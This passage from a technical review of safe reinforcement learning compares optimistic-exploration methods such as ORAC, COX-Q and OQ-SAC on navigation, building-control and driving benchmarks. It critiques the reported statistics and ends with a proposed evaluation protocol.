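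Prioritized sampling biases the critic unless the transitions are reweighted. If an action causes a collision once in a thousand tries and the learner samples collisions ten times as often as other transitions, the critic will learn a risk of about 1% instead of 0.1%. Giving collisions a tenth of the usual weight corrects the average, and they still appear in more batches than under uniform sampling. The updates of $\lambda$ should use uniformly sampled batches or the same weights.

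### Signs that training is failing

The most useful check compares the critics' predicted cost with the cost measured in actual runs. These runs should use the target policy without exploration, start from the same states as the predictions, and apply the critics' discount factor. For a quantile critic, the prediction to compare with the average measured cost is the mean of all quantiles. Wu and colleagues averaged over 100 episodes, and Gao and colleagues over 1,000.

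| What the logs show | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ near zero, measured cost over the limit, prediction too low | underestimated cost | an upper bound on cost, or updating $\lambda$ from measured cost |
| $\lambda$ near zero, prediction accurate, episode cost over the limit | wrong conversion of the limit | recalculating $d$ |
| negative predicted cost | no floor on the critic | keeping predictions at or above zero |
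| return stuck low, $\lambda$ high, prediction too high | excessive caution | a smaller $k$, less truncation or fewer updates per step |
| return stuck low, $\lambda$ near zero | poor exploration or unstable learning | checking the explorer and the actor's learning rate |
| $\lambda$ and cost rising and falling in turn | oscillation around the limit | a larger $c$ or slower updates of $\lambda$ |

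Updating $\lambda$ from measured cost lets it respond to a violation even when the predicted cost is too low. If the measurements come from the explorer's episodes, $\lambda$ responds to the cost incurred during training. Making it respond to the cost of the policy being learned requires separate runs of the target policy, which use extra steps and can cause additional harm on a physical robot.

A low return can have causes unrelated to cost, such as the learning rate. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, raising the actor's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 reduced the return on PointGoal1 to almost zero. ORAC and COX-Q use 0.0003 for their navigation tasks, but with shorter episodes and a longer simulation step, so a learning rate that works in one version of a benchmark can fail in another.

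## What the benchmark tests show

McCarthy and colleagues compared ORAC with WCSAC and with Soft Actor-Critic plus a Lagrange multiplier on two navigation tasks. In PointGoal1, a robot drives to a goal among fixed obstacles. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button while some of the obstacles move. Each collision or wrong button press adds 1 to the cost, which has a limit of 10 per episode.

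Each method had ten training runs of five million steps, and every finished policy then ran for 100 episodes. The ± figures in the table appear to be standard deviations across the ten training runs. The last column is the CVaR that the method was trained to keep at or below 10.

| Task and tail | Method | Reward | Average cost | CVaR for that tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, no tail limit | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 35.1 ± 0.6 | 15.5 ± 5.1 | – |
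| PointGoal1, worst half | WCSAC | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 1.1 | 8.7 ± 2.0 |
| PointGoal1, worst half | ORAC | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 4.9 ± 0.9 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | WCSAC | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.5 | 10.6 ± 5.4 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | ORAC | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 ± 1.1 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, no tail limit | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 14.6 ± 4.7 | 19.7 ± 4.3 | – |
| PointButton1, worst half | WCSAC | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 6.7 ± 2.4 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
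| PointButton1, worst half | ORAC | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 5.4 ± 2.1 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | WCSAC | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | ORAC | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 4.7 ± 1.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

In this table, every difference between ORAC and WCSAC in reward or tail cost is smaller than one standard deviation. McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless call ORAC's 11.2 "significantly higher" than WCSAC's 10.1.

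The standard deviation measures how much individual runs vary. The uncertainty in the average of ten runs, called the *standard error*, is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Here the standard errors are $3.7/\sqrt{10} = 1.17$ and $3.1/\sqrt{10} = 0.98$, which combine to $\sqrt{1.17^2 + 0.98^2} = 1.53$ for the difference between the two averages. The gap of 1.1 is therefore 0.7 standard errors, below the common minimum of two for taking a difference seriously. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about half the time.

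ORAC's average tail cost meets the limit in three of the four settings and WCSAC's in only one, but the gaps between them are too small to show a clear advantage. In one of those three settings, ORAC averages 10.0 and WCSAC 10.6, with a standard deviation of 5.4 for WCSAC. The largest gap, 9.6 for ORAC against 11.9 for WCSAC on PointButton1, is 1.6 standard errors. When the limit applies to the worst quarter of outcomes on PointButton1, both methods exceed it, ORAC by 27% and WCSAC by 14%.

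An average over training runs also doesn't show how many of the policies are safe. If tail costs are roughly Gaussian across runs, ORAC's average of 9.6 and standard deviation of 3.5 imply that about 45% of its policies exceed the limit of 10. For WCSAC in the same setting, the share would be about 75%. The share of runs within the limit is more useful than the average because someone who deploys a robot uses only one policy.

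Soft Actor-Critic with a multiplier fails even the looser test, which limits average cost to 10. Its average costs are 15.5 and 19.7, so its bad tails come partly from poor cost learning and partly from ignoring the tail. Tuning may also matter. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* gave this baseline different networks and learning rates for speed-limit tasks than for goal tasks, while McCarthy and colleagues used one set of learning rates for all three methods on all their tasks.

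### A building with power cuts

CityLearn gives stronger evidence for ORAC. The agent controls a building's temperature for a simulated month of 720 steps. Its reward is higher when it draws less electricity from the grid, and it incurs a cost when the temperature strays from the target. Power cuts occur at random, affect about 10% of steps and can last for hours. The agent can't prevent them, but it can charge a battery beforehand. The cost limit of 720 applies to CVaR at 0.05. McCarthy and colleagues again trained each method ten times, for three million steps.

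| Method | Reward | Average cost | CVaR at 0.05 | Share of outage steps with a temperature violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | −606 ± 8 | 773 ± 15 | 861 ± 27 | 0.73 ± 0.01 |
| WCSAC | −1418 ± 119 | 623 ± 39 | 700 ± 39 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| ORAC | −1299 ± 57 | 630 ± 18 | 703 ± 26 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |

The reward gap of 118 is probably real because it amounts to 2.8 standard errors. It is slightly smaller than WCSAC's standard deviation of 119, but overlapping standard deviations don't by themselves mean that two averages are indistinguishable. The tail costs of 703 and 700 are practically equal, and both are within the limit.

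ORAC's slightly higher tail cost may explain some of its extra reward over WCSAC. The unsafe baseline earns 812 more reward than WCSAC with a tail cost 161 higher, or about 5 units of reward per unit of cost. At that rate, ORAC's 3 extra units of cost would account for about 15 of its 118 extra units of reward, and the rest looks like the result of a better policy. In total, ORAC recovers about 15% of the reward lost for safety under WCSAC.

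ORAC also does better during the power cuts, by about 3 standard errors, but the temperature is still outside the permitted band in roughly two thirds of those steps. As in the maze, the advantage over WCSAC could come from optimism or just from a directed shift.

### Speed limits and the effect of the exploration rule

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on three groups of tasks. In one group, Safe Velocity, four simulated bodies (a hopper, a two-legged walker, an ant and a humanoid) earn reward mainly for moving forward and staying upright. Each step above a set speed adds 1 to the total cost. They trained each method ten times, using the same ten *seeds*, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

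The results are learning curves, with no table of final scores. COX-Q reached high returns in far fewer steps than four on-policy methods, and the test cost of its policies soon fell close to zero. Its training cost stayed roughly level near the cost limit from the middle of training onward, while the training costs of the off-policy comparison methods went higher on one or more bodies. On the humanoid, none of the comparison methods learned to walk fast enough to break the speed limit, so their low costs there are not evidence of safety.

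The main text of the COX-Q paper gives a cost limit of 5 per 1,000-step episode, but the appendix and the list of settings give 25. A training cost of 20 would be four times the first limit but within the second. The limit is more likely to be 25, since that value appears twice and follows an earlier paper's recommendation, but anyone repeating the test should check the published code.

To find out which part of COX-Q helps, Li and colleagues tested two reduced versions on four tasks from Safe Velocity and Safe Navigation. One kept the quantile critics and their pooled estimates but removed optimistic exploration. The other combined the same critics with ORAC's exploration rule. Both achieved higher returns than the other off-policy methods, so most of the gain in return comes from the critics.

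In Safe Velocity, the exploration rule mainly affects the cost incurred during training. Both forms of optimism raised this cost compared with the version that had none, but COX kept it under the limit and ORAC's rule did not. This is the best evidence that COX limits the extra cost caused by optimism, as it was designed to do. A designer who only wants low cost during training would do better to leave optimism out.

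### Navigation, where optimism changes little

Safe Navigation consists of harder versions of ORAC's tasks. Li and colleagues used five of them, in which a point-shaped robot or a two-wheeled car has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The limit is again 10 per 400 steps. COX-Q's return matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, and its lead was clearest on the car's two button tasks and the box task. Four on-policy methods stayed within the limit but had much lower returns.

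COX-Q violated the cost limit early on because it underestimated cost, but its training and test costs both ended below the limit. Li and colleagues also measured the cost critics' error against recorded episodes. COX-Q's error went to zero as training continued, while the other methods' cost estimates stayed too high or kept fluctuating.

But the version without optimistic exploration and the version with ORAC's rule both did about as well. Li and colleagues give two reasons. First, the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases during the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% on the box task, so COX rarely had a conflict to correct. Second, the robot starts training over the cost limit, so COX often shortens its steps.

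These reasons better explain why COX resembles the other two versions than why ORAC's full-length shift made no difference. Li and colleagues also note that most gradients on these tasks are close to zero and very noisy, because rewards and costs are rare. Both rules discard the gradient's size, so they can still move the action a long way when the estimate is nearly flat. The direction is then more or less arbitrary, so this kind of optimism needs critics that have already learned something.

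This comparison suggests that ORAC's shift may add little on navigation tasks once the critics are good. However, it used COX-Q's critics and different tasks, so it doesn't directly test ORAC as published.

The main comparison with ORAC has a similar weakness, because Li and colleagues compared their own method with their own reimplementation of ORAC. They also ran ORAC with their discount factor of 0.975 instead of 0.99, so its critics gave less weight to later outcomes than McCarthy and colleagues intended.

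COP-Q, the later method that estimates reward and safety jointly, has neither optimistic exploration nor quantile critics. Li, Zanger and colleagues compared it with ORAC and CAL on four hard navigation tasks, with six runs per method and the same cost limit of 10. COP-Q's return was comparable to ORAC's on three of the tasks, and its cost settled below the limit. CAL had almost no cost by the end but a much lower return. COP-Q's advantage over CAL comes from a less pessimistic estimate of reward, so excessive caution in the critics seems to hold back learning on these tasks more than undirected exploration does. The comparison did not include COX-Q.

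### Driving through traffic

The third group of COX-Q tests uses SMARTS, a driving simulator in which the surrounding cars react to the agent's car. In three separate tasks, the agent must overtake a slow car on a two-lane highway, turn left through an intersection without traffic lights, and turn left at a T-junction. It sets its acceleration and steering every quarter of a second and has 60 seconds to reach the goal. Its reward is the distance it travels, plus 30 for reaching the goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side has a cost of 10 and ends the episode.

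Li and colleagues tried other cost functions before choosing one that penalizes all these errors equally. When leaving the road was penalized less than a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid crashes. A different cost function could change the ranking of the methods.

Each method was trained once for 512,000 steps in each situation and tested in 2,000 drives. COX-Q had 99 collisions when overtaking, 12 at the intersection and 21 at the T-junction. The table gives these as rates and includes the share of overtaking drives that ran out of time. CPPOPID is an on-policy method that uses the PID multiplier. The ORAC variant combines ORAC's exploration rule with COX-Q's critics.

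| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Timeouts, overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 16.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 9.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| CAL | 9.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| ORAC variant | 4.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 44.4% |
| COX-Q | 5.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |

When overtaking, the ORAC variant and COX-Q had similar collision rates over all drives, but the variant ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 drives, presumably because it stayed behind the slow car. Among drives that didn't run out of time, the variant collided in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5.0%. COX-Q reached the goal in about 95% of all drives and the variant in about 51%. A collision rate should therefore always appear next to a completion rate.

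None of the methods met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows two errors in 2,000 drives. COX-Q made 103 errors (collisions or departures from the road) when overtaking, 14 at the intersection and 21 at the T-junction, which is about 50, 7 and 10 times the limit. Li and colleagues expected this. They set the limit that low to keep the car in the "unsafe" region, where COX has to resolve conflicts between the gradients. Overtaking is also unusually hard in SMARTS because other cars can change lanes instantly and without signalling.

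Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Chance alone makes a count of rare events vary by roughly its square root. At the intersection, 12 collisions against the ORAC variant's 18 is a difference of 6, with an uncertainty of about $\sqrt{12+18} = 5.5$. The difference between 99 and CAL's 186 is far larger than its uncertainty. But this calculation covers only chance variation in the test drives. A second training run could produce a better or worse driver, and 2,000 tests of one driver can't show how much drivers vary between training runs. The 887 timeouts may be typical of the ORAC variant or the result of one unlucky training run.

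The next table counts collisions and departures from the road during training, leaving out the first 5,120 steps.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |
| Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| ORAC variant | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had between 48% and 69% fewer unsafe events than the ORAC variant in all three situations. The two share their critics, so the exploration rule is the likely cause of the difference. Compared with CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, COX-Q had 8% more unsafe events when overtaking, 52% more at the intersection and 7% more at the T-junction. The automatic adjustment of the maximum step was switched off, so these runs test only COX's choice of direction and its check on each single step.

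Whether those extra events are worthwhile depends on how much the finished policy will be used. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more events than CAL in training but made 10 fewer errors in 2,000 test drives. If both phases took place on real roads, the policy would need about 77,000 drives to offset the extra training events. It would need about 2,700 drives for overtaking and about 16,000 for the T-junction. These numbers are very rough because each method had only one training run, but the calculation is worth doing for any method that accepts more harm in training to get a safer policy.

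### An independent test of the tail

Tetteh and Fleming, who were not part of the groups that developed ORAC and COX-Q, tested an ORAC-style method in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026). They used the standard Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it *tail-safe* if its ten highest-cost episodes had an average cost of at most 25. A method passed a task only if every training run produced a tail-safe policy.

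The OQ-SAC method keeps ORAC's confidence bounds and penalizes the worst quarter of predicted cost. Unlike ORAC, it uses a fixed multiplier for each task, replays costly steps more often, and shifts the sampled action by a fixed distance instead of shifting the policy's mean by a multiple of its standard deviation. The table shows averages over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC, worst 10% | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier, return | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier, worst 10% |
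|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 | 0 | 3255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2656 | 0.9 | 2909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1617 | 10.7 | 1273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC passed three of the four speed-limit tasks and none of the navigation tasks. On Walker2d, its average cost was 10.7, less than half the limit, but it failed because one of the five policies reached 28.3. On the box-pushing task, PointPush1, its average cost was 20, within the limit, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was ten times as high.

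OQ-SAC's result on PointButton1 is much worse than ORAC's, although their limits are more similar than they appear. Li and colleagues made each simulation step 2.5 times as long as the standard one, and think McCarthy and colleagues probably did too. An episode of 400 long steps then covers the same simulated time as 1,000 standard steps, and 10 long steps in a hazard last as long as 25 standard ones. The amount of training differs far more, because five million long steps contain 12.5 times as much simulated time as OQ-SAC's one million standard steps. OQ-SAC's multiplier was also fixed, so it couldn't rise when the average cost on this task reached 99.

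A multiplier that responds to cost might not have helped. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1, including a quantile critic with a multiplier based on the tail of recent episodes. As the penalty grew, the return fell toward zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130. They suggest that a method can control the tail only if it often finds episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's test episodes were safe.

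They also ran two of the speed-limit tasks without the optimistic shift. The policies stayed tail-safe in every run, and the return on Hopper was higher without the shift (1162 against 877). With three runs each and standard deviations of 398 and 556, this difference is not evidence that optimism does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. The shift in OQ-SAC is very small, at 0.03 of the action limit, whereas ORAC's initial shift would be 0.4 for a policy with a standard deviation of 0.1. A larger shift might have had a visible effect, for better or worse.

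A much simpler remedy, changing only the average limit, worked on some tasks. Soft Actor-Critic with an ordinary multiplier became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5, in one run each. Its return was lower than OQ-SAC's on HalfCheetah (1693 against 2868) but slightly higher on Hopper (1000 against 877). A paper that proposes a new way to control the tail should include this simple baseline.

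The same baseline can also score differently in different papers. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which averages five runs under a cost limit of 25, describes the on-policy methods CPO and PPO-Lagrangian as generally meeting the limit. Under the same limit, Tetteh and Fleming measured an average cost of 55 for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. CPO averaged 19 there, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. Scores from separate papers therefore can't be ranked together unless the tasks, training time and settings match.

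### Hardware

ORAC and COX-Q seem to have run only in simulation so far. The closest trial on a physical machine used SOOPER, which hands control to a cautious policy when the forecast cost gets too high. Wendl and colleagues trained it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements.

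Training began with a policy from a simulator and continued on the real car, with five random seeds. The measured cost met the constraint throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the starting policy. This shows that a learner can explore optimistically on a real machine without exceeding its cost limit when it has a safe fallback policy and a learned model of the car. ORAC and COX-Q have neither, so we can't infer from this result how they would behave on the same car.

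### A test protocol

A comparison of safe exploration methods should show how safe the agent was during training, how safe each finished policy is, and whether optimism was responsible for the results. The following steps would fill most of the gaps in the tests above.

1. State the task version completely: the simulation step, the episode length, the discount factor, and the limit both per episode and in discounted form.
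2. Train every method at least ten times, with the same seeds and the same effort spent on tuning. Report the cost incurred during the tuning runs as well.
3. Report training cost from the first step, including any random actions at the start. Give the total and the highest average over a stretch of, say, 100 episodes, because a low total can hide a dangerous period.
4. Test each finished policy without exploration. Report reward, average cost, tail cost at the level used in training, and the share of episodes that complete the task. With 100 episodes, the worst 5% is only five episodes, so 1,000 is a better number.
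5. List the results of each training run separately and count how many runs meet the limit. Give standard errors for the differences between methods.
6. Report the error in the critics' predicted cost at several points during training. This shows whether a violation comes from exploration or from a wrong estimate.
7. Run the method with the shift switched off ($\delta = 0$), and again with the shift on but without optimism ($\beta_r = \beta_c = 0$). The first comparison measures the value of a directed shift, and the second measures what the uncertainty estimate adds to it.
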